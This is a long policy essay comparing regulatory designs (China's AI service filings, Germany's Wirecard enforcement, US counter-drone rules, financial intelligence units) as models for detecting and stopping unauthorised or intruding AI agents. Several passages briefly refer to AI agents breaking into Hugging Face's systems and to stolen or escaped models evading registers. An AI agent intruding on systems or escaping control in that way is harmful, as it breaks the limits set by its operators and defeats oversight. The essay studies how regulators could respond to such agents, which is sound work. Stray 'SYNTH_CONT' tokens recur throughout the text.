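The classic defence of duplication is *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) by the political scientist Martin Landau. On this view, a second agency is insurance against a random failure in the first. Freeman and Rossi give the example of an offshore drilling rig, where a Coast Guard inspection may still find a safety problem if the bureau responsible for drilling does not enforce its own standards.

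Later scholars added other benefits of overlap. Jacob Gersen argued in 2006 that overlapping jurisdiction can make agencies compete productively. He paired it with "underlapping" jurisdiction, which leaves a gap between the agencies' mandates. Anne Joseph O'Connell considered whether competition might produce better intelligence on terrorism. *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation* (Camacho and Glicksman, 2019) suggests that more overlap might have stopped financial institutions from choosing the weakest agency as their only regulator. Similar regulator shopping could happen with AI agents in Europe, where an agent's supervisor depends on who owns it.

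Overlapping mandates can insure against one agency missing a case. If two agencies each notice 60% of unauthorised deployments and their misses are independent, both miss a case only 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), so together they notice 84%.

Independence is a strong assumption here, because two agencies that rely on the same incident reports will miss the same incidents. If 30% of deployments leave no trace outside the company, neither agency will notice them. Each can still notice 60% of all cases by finding about 86% of the rest, but together they find only 69%, because both miss the same 30%. A second agency is worth much more if it has its own source, such as cloud companies' customer records.

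The calculation also assumes that neither agency relaxes when it knows the other is watching. If each lets its detection rate slip from 60% to 35%, both miss 0.65 × 0.65 = 42% of cases, and together they detect 58%. The government then pays for two agencies but catches slightly fewer cases than one diligent agency would. On these assumptions, two agencies match one diligent agency when each detects about 37% of cases.

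### When the second agency makes matters worse

*A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) presents a formal model in which a political principal, such as a legislature, decides how many agencies should handle a task. The agencies have their own policy preferences and choose how hard to work, whereas earlier work had treated their actions as given. In the model, several agencies can do worse than one because each has a reason to leave the effort to the others.

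Ting concludes that duplication can help a legislature when the agencies' preferences differ from its own. It helps less if even one agency roughly shares the legislature's preferences, and it may be unnecessary if the legislature can take the task away from an agency that performs badly. For AI, this suggests adding a second monitoring agency when the existing one belongs to a department that also promotes the industry. If the existing agency is committed but underfunded, increasing its budget is probably a better use of the money.

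William Buzbee was more pessimistic in *Recognizing the Regulatory Commons* (2003). In Biber's summary, Buzbee argued that overlapping jurisdiction can encourage agencies to free-ride on one another and leave a problem underregulated. Jason Marisam went further in 2011, arguing that the most common result of giving agencies duplicate powers is that one of them abdicates. This is a serious problem for Landau's argument, because a second agency provides no insurance if it has stopped working, even though an organisation chart would still show both agencies as responsible.

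The abdication argument also has a weakness, because two agencies with the same legal power are seldom identical. Freeman and Rossi point to competition law, which both the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission enforce. The department can seek criminal penalties, while the commission is independent of the president and tends to look for remedies that govern future conduct. Removing one of them would save money but lose some of these tools. The overlap also has drawbacks, as the two agencies have quarrelled about enforcement policy.

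Companies bear some of those costs. In *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues studied partnerships between the Chinese government and private contractors and found that redundant bureaucracy was associated with higher compliance costs. Two AI regulators could demand separate reports on the same incident while a company's engineers were still trying to contain it.

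Biber thinks the value of overlap depends on the policy area, the agencies' cultures and goals, and politics, and calls for more empirical research. That seems right. A government can't use Landau's insurance argument or Ting's model to predict how much a particular agency will relax its efforts. But it can make relaxing harder by giving each agency a duty to look for unauthorised deployments, not just the power to do so, and by counting each agency's findings separately.

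The two agencies' powers over a case also matter. Gersen (2014), in *Administrative Law Goes to Wall Street*, distinguishes "either-or" enforcement from arrangements nicknamed "mother-may-I", in which one agency must go through another. Suppose, for example, that each of two agencies would stop 60% of unlawful deployments but also mistakenly stop 5% of lawful ones, and that their judgements are independent.

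| Rule | Unlawful deployments they stop | Lawful deployments they stop by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Either agency may stop a deployment | 84% | About 10% |
| Both agencies must agree | 36% | 0.25% |

Enforcement is also harder to corrupt when either agency can act alone. Biber notes that an interest group must then capture both agencies to stop them. If both have to agree, a company can block action by capturing just one.

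Deliberately overlapping mandates work well for responding to an intruding agent, at least at the beginning. The agent may do its damage within hours, and a short mistaken interruption usually does less harm than letting a real intrusion continue, so it makes sense to let more than one body look for such agents and issue temporary orders to stop them. Once the agent has stopped, one agency should take charge of the investigation, since two sets of investigators could contaminate the evidence and demand different things from the same engineers.

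### China's filing system

Regulators can address unfiled launches by requiring registration before launch, as China has done for public generative AI services since 2023. China's system combines several of these designs. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, adopted the interim measures, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), with the agreement of six other bodies, including the ministries responsible for public security, industry and education. The measures took effect on 15 August 2023.

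A company that offers the public its own model normally makes a filing. The Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, explains that provincial offices pass these applications to the national CAC, which publishes a number for each service whose application succeeds. If the company's product only calls a model that somebody else has filed, the local cyberspace office normally registers the product.

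Both routes cover services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, a phrase broad enough to include most chatbots. Companies must also file certain algorithms with the government, but under the rule in the Guangzhou guide they have ten working days after the service starts to do so. A product could therefore be lawfully online before its algorithm filing is complete, even though the model filing is a condition of entering the market.

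The system includes a clever labelling rule. According to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), an application that is already online should show the name and number of the filed or registered service it uses, either prominently or on its product page. A customer, a rival or an app store can then check the number against the official list. A missing filing usually leaves no visible sign, so the rule is an easy way to get more people looking for one. A company could still copy another service's number, and the person checking would have to compare the names as well to catch it.

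### Filings and removals

The register has grown quickly. *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025) gives the early filing totals, and *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (MLex, 2026) gives both totals for the end of 2025. The April 2026 figures come from *企业AI备案了吗？* (Mondaq, 2026), a legal analysis, and the October figures come from the CAC's notice.

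| Date | Services filed nationally | Applications registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | No figure |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Local offices registered about 24 applications a month in the first four months of 2026 and about 71 a month in the next six. The increase coincided with a national campaign that the CAC announced on 30 April. People's Daily's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) reports that officials would check large models' compliance with the registration rules, their safety reviews and their training data. Some companies probably registered because they feared the campaign, but others may have launched more products, so the whole increase cannot be treated as better compliance.

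Such campaigns are a regular feature of Chinese internet regulation. One in 2025 also began with unfiled models, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. In Shanghai, the cyberspace office had 15 large platforms search for offending AI products, advertisements and tutorials. By June 2025 the platforms had taken more than 2,700 AI agents offline.

*Chinese internet regulator announces progress in AI rectification campaign* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the authorities removed more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents, in the first phase of the 2026 campaign. The CAC set up a platform for public complaints, and local offices organised much of the work. Beijing combined platforms' own checks with routine monitoring, technical screening and verification of individual cases, while Guangdong brought several departments together. Huawei added an AI registration check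 to its app store. The state can therefore remove many unregistered apps without finding their developers, because the app store controls customers' access to them.

The second phase concentrated on how people used AI, including for impersonation and false information. According to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), the authorities had dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps by early September, and app stores run by Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo were rechecking apps they had already listed. The drop from 14,000 to 2,400 is poor evidence that behaviour was improving, because the campaign had changed its targets.

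These totals come from the regulator and state media. The 14,000 products are more than six times the number of filed and registered services, but officials also removed products for weak content filters or missing labels, and they have not said how many were unregistered. There is also no published estimate of how many unregistered services remain online, so outsiders cannot calculate what share the CAC finds.

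### The police take a second look

China also has some useful overlap between regulators' mandates. In 2026 the police inspected AI models and services that had already completed the CAC's procedures. Over 60% of the companies inspected had problems with the sourcing, labelling or use of training data, according to Global Times' *Chinese police find AI training data problems at over 60% of firms* (2026). More than 200 services had not complied with China's separate cybersecurity protection scheme. The police also found basic faults such as weak passwords.

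These findings support Landau's case for a second agency. The police applied cybersecurity and data rules as well as checking content, so they were less likely to repeat the registrar's mistakes. Their results do not prove that the CAC was careless, since a company's practices can get worse after it files, but they are a strong argument against treating registration as a safety certificate. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国公安部网安局：逾六成受检企业AI训练数据存在合规问题* reports that the police also said a filing lets a service enter the market but does not prove that it is safe.

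The police also found that many companies still misunderstood the registration rules after more than two years. They thought a business using a model had no duties of its own if the developer had already filed the model. But a business that offers a service built on the model to the public must separately register the service and assess its safety. Much of the missing paperwork may therefore come from confusion, and a clear message from model developers to their customers might fix more of it than another round of removals.

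### Outside the register

Article 2 of the measures exempts organisations from China's filing rules if they develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in the country. According to Mondaq, a tool open only to a company's own staff normally needs neither a filing nor a registration, though data-protection law still applies. An internal model like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in would fall outside the register.

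The boundary between the two routes is also uncertain. A business that only writes prompts for a filed model or connects it to a database can usually register its product locally. If it retrains the model substantially, it may need a new national filing. The public rules set no numerical threshold for substantial retraining, so Mondaq recommends looking at whether the weights or capabilities have changed and who controls the result. A developer could reasonably choose the wrong route by mistake, or exploit the uncertainty.

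China has a powerful internet regulator, but its trade officials handle releases of AI models abroad, including prohibited supply. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax, two leading Chinese developers, completed registration for releasing model weights openly and licensing models overseas. MiniMax said it had completed the Commerce Ministry's registration for technology exports. In October 2026 the Commerce and Science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, which would also cover models deployed abroad if they contained restricted technology.

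The CAC would probably notice a stolen copy only if the thief opened a public service without a filing number. Someone using the weights privately has no reason to list a service in an app store. The register is no better at catching an agent that breaks into computers, because a properly filed model can do that too. The police complained that most operators focused their security work on stopping models from saying the wrong thing and lacked verifiable control over outputs and the movement of data.

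Under China's cybersecurity reporting measures, as Mondaq describes them, most network operators must report an incident above a certain level of seriousness to the provincial cyberspace office within four hours of discovering or learning of it. This deadline is much stricter than New York's, but it would not have helped in a case like the Australian Medicare breach, which the operator did not notice.

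## Joining detection and response: accounting fraud in Germany and drones in the United States

Germany and the United States have each had to fix a system in which the people who could detect a problem could not act on it. The German accountants who examined listed companies' books could not make anyone answer their questions. American police were usually the first to respond to a stray drone at an airport, but had almost no lawful way to bring it down. Germany gave detection and response to one regulator, while the United States kept them separate and let many more agencies qualify for each.

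### Germany's two stages of accounting control

From 2005, a private association called the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP) checked whether listed companies' accounts followed the rules. Companies took part voluntarily. BaFin, the federal financial regulator, had the public powers. It could ask FREP to examine a company if it had specific signs of a serious accounting breach, but it could normally open its own examination only if the company refused to cooperate or rejected FREP's findings, or if BaFin had "substantial doubts" about FREP's work.

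FREP had a reasonable defence of this system. It hired experienced accountants and believed that companies spoke to them openly because FREP could not punish anyone. After the payments company Wirecard collapsed, the EU's securities authority, ESMA, reviewed both bodies. Its *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020) reports that companies refused to cooperate in only 33 of 1,537 examinations, or about 2%. They rejected FREP's findings in another 68 cases, and BaFin then found errors in roughly 80% of those.

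Those are good results for a system that deals with honest mistakes, but they are less reassuring about fraud, because a company that invents its revenue has good reason to look cooperative.

### Wirecard, from the first articles to the collapse

Wirecard processed electronic payments. It said that partner companies handled payments on its behalf in countries where it had no licence. The Financial Times began to question Wirecard's accounts in April 2015, while FREP was examining the 2014 accounts, which it had chosen by rotation. A whistleblower wrote to FREP with similar doubts in September 2016, but FREP closed the examination in December without finding an error. FREP did not select the accounts for 2015, 2016 or 2017 for examination, and BaFin did not ask it to.

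New allegations in January 2019 finally prompted BaFin to make a request.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 January 2019 | The Financial Times reports suspected forgery at Wirecard in Singapore |
| 15 February 2019 | BaFin asks FREP to examine Wirecard's accounts for the first half of 2018 |
| 18 February 2019 | BaFin bans short selling of Wirecard shares (bets that the price will fall) for two months |
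| 29 March 2019 | The Financial Times questions whether the partner companies' business is real |
| 10 April 2019 | BaFin files a criminal complaint against investors and two journalists on suspicion of market manipulation |
| 21 October 2019 | Wirecard hires the accounting firm KPMG to investigate; a few days later FREP decides to wait for the results |
| 30 October 2019 | FREP extends its examination to the partner business |
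| 28 April 2020 | Wirecard publishes KPMG's report, which could not verify important revenues and bank balances |
| 7 and 14 May 2020 | BaFin concludes that it has no substantial doubts about FREP's examination |
| 18 June 2020 | BaFin tells prosecutors about forged bank confirmations for €1.9 billion |
| 25 June 2020 | Wirecard files for insolvency |
| 24 July 2020 | BaFin opens its own examination of the accounts |

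BaFin began its own examination 525 days after its request to FREP and 29 days after Wirecard's insolvency. By then the company had admitted that the €1.9 billion supposedly held in trust accounts in the Philippines probably did not exist.

FREP had spent much of this time waiting. In April 2019 it asked Wirecard for permission to speak to the company's auditor, EY. It received no formal approval and did not repeat the request until May 2020. Under the law, a company could withhold this permission without counting as uncooperative, so a refusal would not have allowed BaFin to take over. But FREP also missed opportunities, such as a meeting with Wirecard's management that the company seems to have offered in January 2020.

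Waiting for KPMG was more defensible. The firm spent six months on the investigation, with 40 people and a budget of €10 million, far beyond FREP's means. But FREP did not ask for KPMG's terms of engagement until mid-December, and received them in late January. Until then it could not check whether the investigation was independent or covered the right questions. After KPMG reported that it lacked sufficient evidence for about €1 billion of payments into trust accounts, FREP took 24 days to send Wirecard its questions.

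### Why neither body went to the prosecutors sooner

The problems were with the two bodies' powers, the information they exchanged and their judgement. ESMA considered the staff of both skilled and numerous enough for the work.

Only the public prosecutor had full forensic powers to investigate fraud. Prosecutors depended on BaFin and FREP to report suspicions, but both bodies thought they needed strong evidence before reporting them, and ESMA concluded that they might not have had the powers to collect that evidence. BaFin and FREP also disagreed about what each was supposed to do in cases of suspected fraud.

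BaFin's power to take over an examination had a similar flaw. BaFin could use it only if it had substantial doubts about FREP's work, but it requested and received too little information to assess that work properly. A regulator in that position will usually find no reason to intervene.

Confidentiality rules made this worse. If the body that oversees auditors concluded that a company's auditor had broken the audit rules, it could not tell BaFin or FREP. The rules also limited what BaFin and FREP could share with each other, as ESMA had pointed out in 2017.

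Some of the failures were unrelated to the two stages. BaFin's accounting team did not know about relevant press articles, even some that had caused a sharp fall in Wirecard's share price. Other teams did not pass on a complaint because they thought it concerned only their own work. BaFin's market-abuse investigators did read the press, but they investigated whether Wirecard's critics were manipulating the market.

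ESMA warned against relying on hindsight and generalising from one case. It believed a more thorough examination might have exposed the fraud earlier, but said nobody could be certain. That caution seems fair for 2019 and 2020. The missed years before then are harder to excuse, since newspapers had already published the allegations.

### One regulator since 2022

ESMA assumed in its recommendations that Germany would keep its two-stage system, but Germany abolished it. Under the Financial Market Integrity Strengthening Act of 2021, BaFin took over all examinations of listed companies' accounts from January 2022. BaFin can demand information from auditors and other third parties and, with a court's permission, search premises. The Act also restricted share dealing by BaFin's employees, some of whom had traded in Wirecard.

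BaFin now runs the examinations and sets its own priorities for them. PwC's *Consistency and realism required* reports that for the 2025 accounts BaFin is concentrating on management reports, in which executives describe the company's position and prospects. This confirms that BaFin is doing the work, but does not show whether it would catch another Wirecard sooner. Frauds on that scale are so rare that several years without one could be due to good supervision or luck. A more useful measure would be the time between a credible allegation and BaFin's first compulsory demand for evidence.

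One drawback of the merger was that Germany closed FREP, the more independent of the two bodies, and gave its work to BaFin, which had filed a complaint against journalists. ESMA had found that FREP fully met its expectations on independence, while BaFin met them only partially. BaFin reported to the finance ministry often and in detail, sometimes before it acted. ESMA found no concrete evidence that the ministry had influenced the Wirecard case, but it considered the risk real. The merger also lost whatever openness companies had shown to FREP's examiners, who could not punish them.

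I still expect the merged system to do better, because BaFin no longer has to prove that somebody else is doing a bad job before it can start.

ESMA's findings also suggest problems that the merger did not fix. Prosecutors are still separate from BaFin, complaints can still get stuck between teams inside BaFin, and the law cannot make officials take newspaper reports seriously. German powers also do not reach a bank in the Philippines or a payment company in Dubai, so BaFin would again have to ask foreign regulators for help, as it did in June 2020.

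### Lessons from Wirecard for AI regulators

An AI regulator would need a power like BaFin's new one to question third parties without the company's consent. If a developer could decide whether its cloud provider or outside testers may talk to the regulator, an investigation could stall as FREP's did with EY. Where two bodies share the work, the second should be able to take over after a fixed deadline, without having to show that the first has failed.

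The KPMG episode is also relevant to the outside auditors promised under the White House accord. A regulator that learns of an escaped agent should read the terms of engagement of the developer's auditor in the first week, and keep asking its own questions while the auditor works. It may be tempted to wait for the auditor instead, because the auditor will probably have more staff and better access.

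The comparison with Wirecard is limited because AI models can be copied. Wirecard's fraud depended on one company's accounts and ended when the company could no longer keep up the false accounts. Shutting down an AI developer, however, does not stop a stolen copy of its model from running on a server in another country. A merged authority would therefore help most when developers hide problems, and much less when someone has stolen a model.

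### Drones near American airports

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) registers drones and authorises their flights in controlled airspace, which surrounds many airports. But it could not normally do anything about a drone that ignored its rules. Until December 2025, only the departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Defense and Energy had express authority to use counter-drone technology. The FAA could use it only for testing.

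GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2024), a report by Congress's auditors, cites more than 2,000 drone sightings near American airports since 2021. In 2021 and 2022, pilots took evasive action in 63 drone incidents, four of which involved commercial aircraft. A sighting is only a report, so the evasive manoeuvres are probably the better guide to the danger. Industry representatives told the auditors that most of the drone pilots were careless or did not know the rules.

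Airport emergency plans relied on local police to respond first. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and the Evolving Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems (C-UAS) Landscape* (2026), a police officer who jammed or seized a drone risked breaking federal laws on communications, computer intrusion and the destruction of aircraft. Homeland Security or the Justice Department could bring counter-drone equipment to an airport only after the secretary or the attorney general had designated the airport for protection.

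The law even discouraged people from detecting drones. Radar was unlikely to cause legal trouble, but using equipment that reads the signals between a drone and its controller might count as wiretapping. GAO interviewed representatives of five airports, a small sample. Two airports had installed detection equipment, although one of them doubted its authority to use it. A third had abandoned its plans, and the other two had not tried because they thought they lacked the authority. None had equipment to stop a drone. Representatives of all five said that detection equipment would be valuable.

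### Remote ID and access to the register

The FAA generally requires drones to broadcast their location and an identifying signal, known as Remote ID, by means such as Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. The agency calls it a "digital license plate". Police can use it to find out who is flying a drone if they can match the signal to the register.

GAO's *Drones* (June 2024) reported that the police forces it contacted knew little about Remote ID, and that the FAA had no timetable for giving them direct access to registration data. The FAA has since built an interface called DiSCVR that lets authorised users look up a drone's registration and flight authorisation. Homeland Security signed an agreement to use it. The Justice Department opted out and, according to the FAA in January 2026, had no direct access to the data. This gap is odd because the FBI is part of the Justice Department and trains the local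 police who are now allowed to stop drones.

Homeland Security was also building an app to give police the information in the field. It expected to finish by the end of August 2025, but GAO asked for an update in January 2026 and was left waiting for a reply. In March 2026, the FAA demonstrated at a police conference an application for viewing registration data.

Remote ID helps with careless pilots, who have no reason to hide. A smuggler can fly a drone that does not broadcast, so police still need other ways to detect it.

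### Separate certificates for watching and stopping

Congress extended counter-drone powers to state, local, tribal and territorial police and prison agencies in December 2025, through the SAFER SKIES Act. The FBI could cover only a fraction of the special events it had authority to protect. By 20 June 2026, during the football World Cup, federal agencies had recorded more than 600 drone incursions into restricted airspace around the American venues, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule* (2026).

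The Department of Homeland Security and the Justice Department issued an interim rule that took effect on 1 July 2026, before the public had commented on it. Homeland Security's *6 CFR Part 124* sets out two certificates. The rule uses "mitigation" to mean interfering with a drone in flight. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) describes the courses.

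| | Detection and warning certificate | Mitigation certificate |
|---|---|---|
| What the holder may do | Detect and track a drone, warn its pilot, and confiscate it once it is no longer flying | Jam, take over, disable or destroy a drone |
| Training | Free online course with a test | Two-week residential course; a shorter one for prison staff |
| Other qualifications | A job protecting people or property at an eligible agency | The same, plus a detection certificate and a drone pilot's certificate |
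| Advance notice to federal agencies | None for equipment that emits no radio waves and does not affect aviation safety, though the agency must submit a plan | Normally 30 days |

Officers who hold only the detection certificate may not interfere with a drone in flight, even in an emergency. They must call a colleague with the mitigation certificate or ask for federal help. The rule therefore keeps a hand-over between detection and response but allows both officers to work for the same agency.

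An officer with the mitigation certificate must have grounds to believe that the drone poses a credible threat, and must use the least disruptive method that will work. If life is in imminent danger and there is no time to coordinate in advance, the officer can act first, and the agency must notify the federal authorities within two hours. A superior may order the officer to hold back, but may not order an intervention that the officer considers unjustified.

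The agency must normally alert the FAA within five minutes of activating mitigation equipment and file a report within 48 hours of taking action. It can generally keep intercepted drone communications for no more than 180 days. Agencies that knowingly skip the required federal coordination risk fines of up to $100,000 per violation.

The rule also requires a federal agency to coordinate federal and local teams working at the same event. A local agency that refuses this coordination may not operate there. Local agencies whose operations overlap must choose a leader or agree on a joint arrangement. If they cannot do so within 48 hours of learning about the overlap, the FBI and Homeland Security may assign areas and radio frequencies.

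### The price of wider powers

By 1 July 2026 the FBI's centre had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service. That is little more than one officer per agency, too few to cover every shift. An accredited agency may help its neighbours under a written agreement, so small police forces need not buy their own equipment. But many places will still have nobody nearby who can lawfully stop a drone. The detection course is free, whereas a small force may find it difficult to send an officer away for two weeks.

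More jammers also mean more risk to other users of the airwaves. CTIA, the American wireless industry's trade association, has asked the federal communications regulator to reconsider its decisions supporting the new rule. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026) reports CTIA's argument that one ruling departs from the regulator's own interpretation of jamming. When GAO last reported in March 2026, the FAA had not finished assessing how counter-drone equipment would affect routine drone traffic.

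Airports and owners of critical infrastructure without an eligible police agency of their own still cannot use these powers and have to ask such an agency for protection. The rule requires police agencies to report how many of these requests they receive, how many they cannot meet and why. The local agencies' authority ends on 31 December 2031 (FCC, 2026), and the reports will give Congress some evidence when it considers whether to extend the powers again.

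### Stopping a drone and stopping an AI agent

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it awkward to prosecute the developer of an intruding agent, also restricted police who wanted to take over a drone. The Department of Homeland Security lists the Act among the laws that certified officers may set aside when they follow the rule. An official who enters someone else's server to stop an AI agent could need similar protection. A cloud company can already disconnect its own machines, so this protection would matter mainly when the server's owner is absent or refuses to help.

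Separate certificates could also work for AI. Many officials could learn to recognise an agent's traces and preserve logs, while a smaller group could order a shutdown. But banning detection staff from taking any action would be a mistake. The ban makes sense for drones, because a falling aircraft or a badly aimed jammer can kill someone. Pausing a program on one server is usually less dangerous and easier to reverse. Detection staff could be allowed to order a pause of an hour or two while a more senior colleague reviews the evidence.

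An equivalent of Remote ID would be useful for agents that stray by accident. If the agents that broke into Hugging Face had carried an identifier that Hugging Face or the FBI could look up and link to OpenAI, tracing them might have taken minutes instead of days. Internal test models would need identifiers too. But a thief would remove the identifier from a stolen copy, just as a smuggler flies a drone without Remote ID.

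The American decision to let local police act against drones is the feature that transfers least well to AI. A drone is in one place, so the nearest trained officer can often reach it, and bringing it down ends the flight. An AI model can run on many servers at once, so shutting down one copy might leave the others running and warn whoever controls them. Local police can still take a victim's report and secure the evidence, but the order to stop should come from a body that can contact many cloud companies at once and has counterparts abroad who can be reached at night.

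## Linking separate agencies: how reports of financial crime reach investigators

Banks in most countries must report customers whom they suspect of handling criminal money. The reports go to a financial intelligence unit (FIU), a central office that analyses them and passes the useful ones to police and prosecutors. Supervisors such as BaFin check that banks file these reports. Governments separated these jobs deliberately. The Egmont Group, the international network of FIUs, now has 182 members.

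Germany's financial intelligence unit can sort banks' reports of suspected money laundering before anyone opens an investigation, because the rule that obliges German prosecutors to pursue suspected crimes does not apply to it. The German finance ministry's *100.000 unbearbeitete Geldwäsche-Verdachtsmeldungen* (2023) explains that the unit is purely administrative and that the law treats the reports as business notices, not criminal complaints.

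### The international standard

The rules come from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that also inspects countries' compliance. It adopted the current *FATF Recommendations* (2012) in February 2012 and last amended them in June 2026. Five of the recommendations set out how reports of financial crime reach investigators.

| Recommendation | What a country's law should provide |
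|---|---|
| 20 | Financial institutions must report suspicions promptly to the FIU |
| 21 | Institutions that report in good faith are safe from lawsuits and prosecution for doing so, and may not tell the customer |
| 29 | An independent FIU receives and analyses the reports, and can ask for more information |
| 30 | Named law-enforcement authorities are responsible for investigating money laundering |
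| 31 | Those authorities can demand records, search premises, take statements and seize evidence |

FATF clarified Recommendation 21 in 2017 because the ban on warning customers could clash with a bank's duty to share information within its group. It revised Recommendations 30 and 31 in 2023 to improve the recovery of criminal assets.

### One report, from the bank to the prosecutor

Suppose a café in Hamburg suddenly receives €200,000 from strangers in four countries, and the owner asks the bank to send it all to Dubai. Under CFATF's *FATF Recommendation 20*, the bank should report this if it "suspects or has reasonable grounds to suspect" that the money is criminal, even without proof of a crime.

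The bank must report without delay, whereas American banks normally have 30 days from detecting the facts. It must hold the payment until the FIU or a prosecutor approves it, or until three working days have passed without a ban. Staff have to explain the delay to the owner without mentioning the report. If the money turns out to come from an honest sale, the owner can sue the bank for reporting it only if the bank filed a false report deliberately or through gross negligence.

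Analysts at the FIU then compare the report with other information, including police records. Since November 2022 they have handled simple cases through a short standard procedure and kept complex ones, such as those involving politicians, for deeper analysis. If they connect the money with a crime, they must pass the case to prosecutors. Otherwise the unit keeps the report in a database, compares it with new information and normally deletes it after three years. In 2022 the unit passed on 15.3% of about 337,000 reports, according to R&W (2024), a German legal publisher.

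The unit can also temporarily block transactions on its own. PayTechLaw's *FIU Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports that the unit did this in 106 cases in 2025, up from 50 in 2024. More than half of the 2025 cases began with information from abroad. Detection and enforcement are therefore not fully separate, which is useful because the unit can stop money from leaving while another authority decides whether to prosecute.

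Prosecutors must also tell the unit how a case ended, and the unit must tell banks within a reasonable time whether their reports were relevant. The law does not require the unit to respond to every report. According to *Missstände bei der Financial Intelligence Unit* (2023), the German government's answer to questions from parliament, the unit gives banks this feedback mainly through quarterly summaries and occasional telephone calls.

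### How many reports lead anywhere

The American unit, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), by contrast, analyses relatively few reports itself and lets 464 federal, state and local agencies search its database. The American figures here come from FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), except for the approximate staff number.

| | United States, fiscal year 2025 | Germany, 2025 |
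|---|---|---|
| Suspicious-activity reports | 4.8 million | 374,693 |
| Staff of the unit | About 300 | 769 in March 2023, including 249 on loan; 720 permanent posts planned by 2026 |
| Analyses sent to other authorities | About 540 | 67,024 |
| Searches by other authorities | 63.9 million | No figure |
| Known results | 11.7% of the tax authority's new criminal investigations began with a bank's report | Prosecutors sent 41,743 replies, of which 1,669 (4%) concerned an indictment, judgment or other court decision |

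Neither country can say what share of its reports investigators used, but the FBI's figures give a rough idea. Suspects in five of its programmes appeared in about 20,000 suspicious-activity reports in 2025, or roughly 0.4% of the total. The real share is higher because other agencies also use the reports. However, a report that names a suspect may not have helped to catch that person.

The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that criticises these rules, estimates that the tax authority carried out 2,631 criminal investigations in 2025, which would mean about 275 began with a suspicious-activity report. That is tiny beside 4.8 million, but it leaves out the reports' more common use, adding evidence to an existing case. In a FinCEN survey, 91% of the database users who responded found the data valuable, though FinCEN warns that a low response rate may limit the usefulness of that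 result.

The German unit similarly argues that when prosecutors drop a money-laundering case, the unit's information may still have helped them with the underlying fraud or drug offence. That is plausible, but PayTechLaw points out that the unit has published no solid data to show it.

### Why banks report too much and hear too little

A bank risks a large fine if it misses a suspicious payment and very little if it files a useless report. FinCEN, which also enforces the reporting rules, imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal year 2025. Suppose that writing a report costs $50 and a missed case brings a fine of $1 million. The bank saves money by reporting whenever the chance of such a fine exceeds

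50 / 1,000,000 = 0.005%,

or one in 20,000. Officials call the result defensive reporting.

Adams and Reese's *SAR Quality Over Quantity*, by a former tax investigator, describes many past reports as based largely on cash activity and fixed thresholds. In Germany, reports rose by 41% in 2025, mainly because of banks, while the number of analyses that the FIU passed on fell by 24%. The FIU passed on 33 analyses for every 100 incoming reports in 2024 and 18 in 2025, but this comparison is rough because one analysis can combine several reports, as FIU Deutschland's *Jahresbericht 2024* notes. The FIU says it is concentrating on riskier cases.

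Banks might report more selectively if they knew which reports had helped investigators, but American auditors have repeatedly found gaps in the feedback banks receive. In 2019 GAO found that measures of the reports' usefulness existed but did not consistently reach the banks, according to RegReport's *GAO lists 4 recommendations for improving communications about BSA/AML reporting* (2019). ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022) quotes a later finding that FinCEN could not give banks comprehensive feedback because most law-enforcement agencies did not record how they used the reports. GAO (2024) found that banks were still asking for better guidance and that the government still did not collect comprehensive data on results.

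Too many reports can also hide a pattern. PayTechLaw describes a credit-card fraud that affected more than 4.3 million cardholders and caused losses of over €300 million. It ran for years even though banks and others had filed several hundred suspicious-activity reports.

Germany has tried to improve the reports. Since March 2026 the system has rejected any report with an empty compulsory field. This may not help much, because banks were already filling in the fields, often with the wrong information. In *Unbeantwortete und weitere offene Fragen zu Missständen bei der Financial Intelligence Unit* (2023), the German government admitted that these errors prevented it from calculating how much money a large set of reports involved. A more promising idea, which the Financial Intelligence Unit and BaFin were working on in 2023, is a list of typical cases that banks need not report.

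### Germany's 289,823 unfinished reports

The German unit moved from the federal police to the customs service in June 2017 and fell behind almost at once. The Left party's *Dauerkrise in der Geldwäschebekämpfung* (2019), an opposition group's reading of official answers, puts the early backlog at up to 30,000 reports. The unit cleared it and in January 2020 introduced a procedure in which staff would pick out the risky reports and the heads of the operational sections would assign them to analysts.

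The section heads assigned reports only when analysts had time, contrary to internal instructions. The unit's leaders did not count the waiting reports.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | FATF inspects Germany without learning of the new backlog |
| 16 February 2022 | The unit's head, Christof Schulte, tells a parliamentary committee that there is no backlog; he later explains that he meant reports sent by fax |
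| 26 August 2022 | The unit mentions a considerable number of unfinished reports in a routine update to the finance ministry |
| 24 October 2022 | The ministry tells the committee about 100,963 risky reports that nobody had finished processing |
| 15 December 2022 | Schulte resigns |
| 3 February 2023 | The ministry discloses another 188,860 reports of unclear status, which brings the total to 289,823 |

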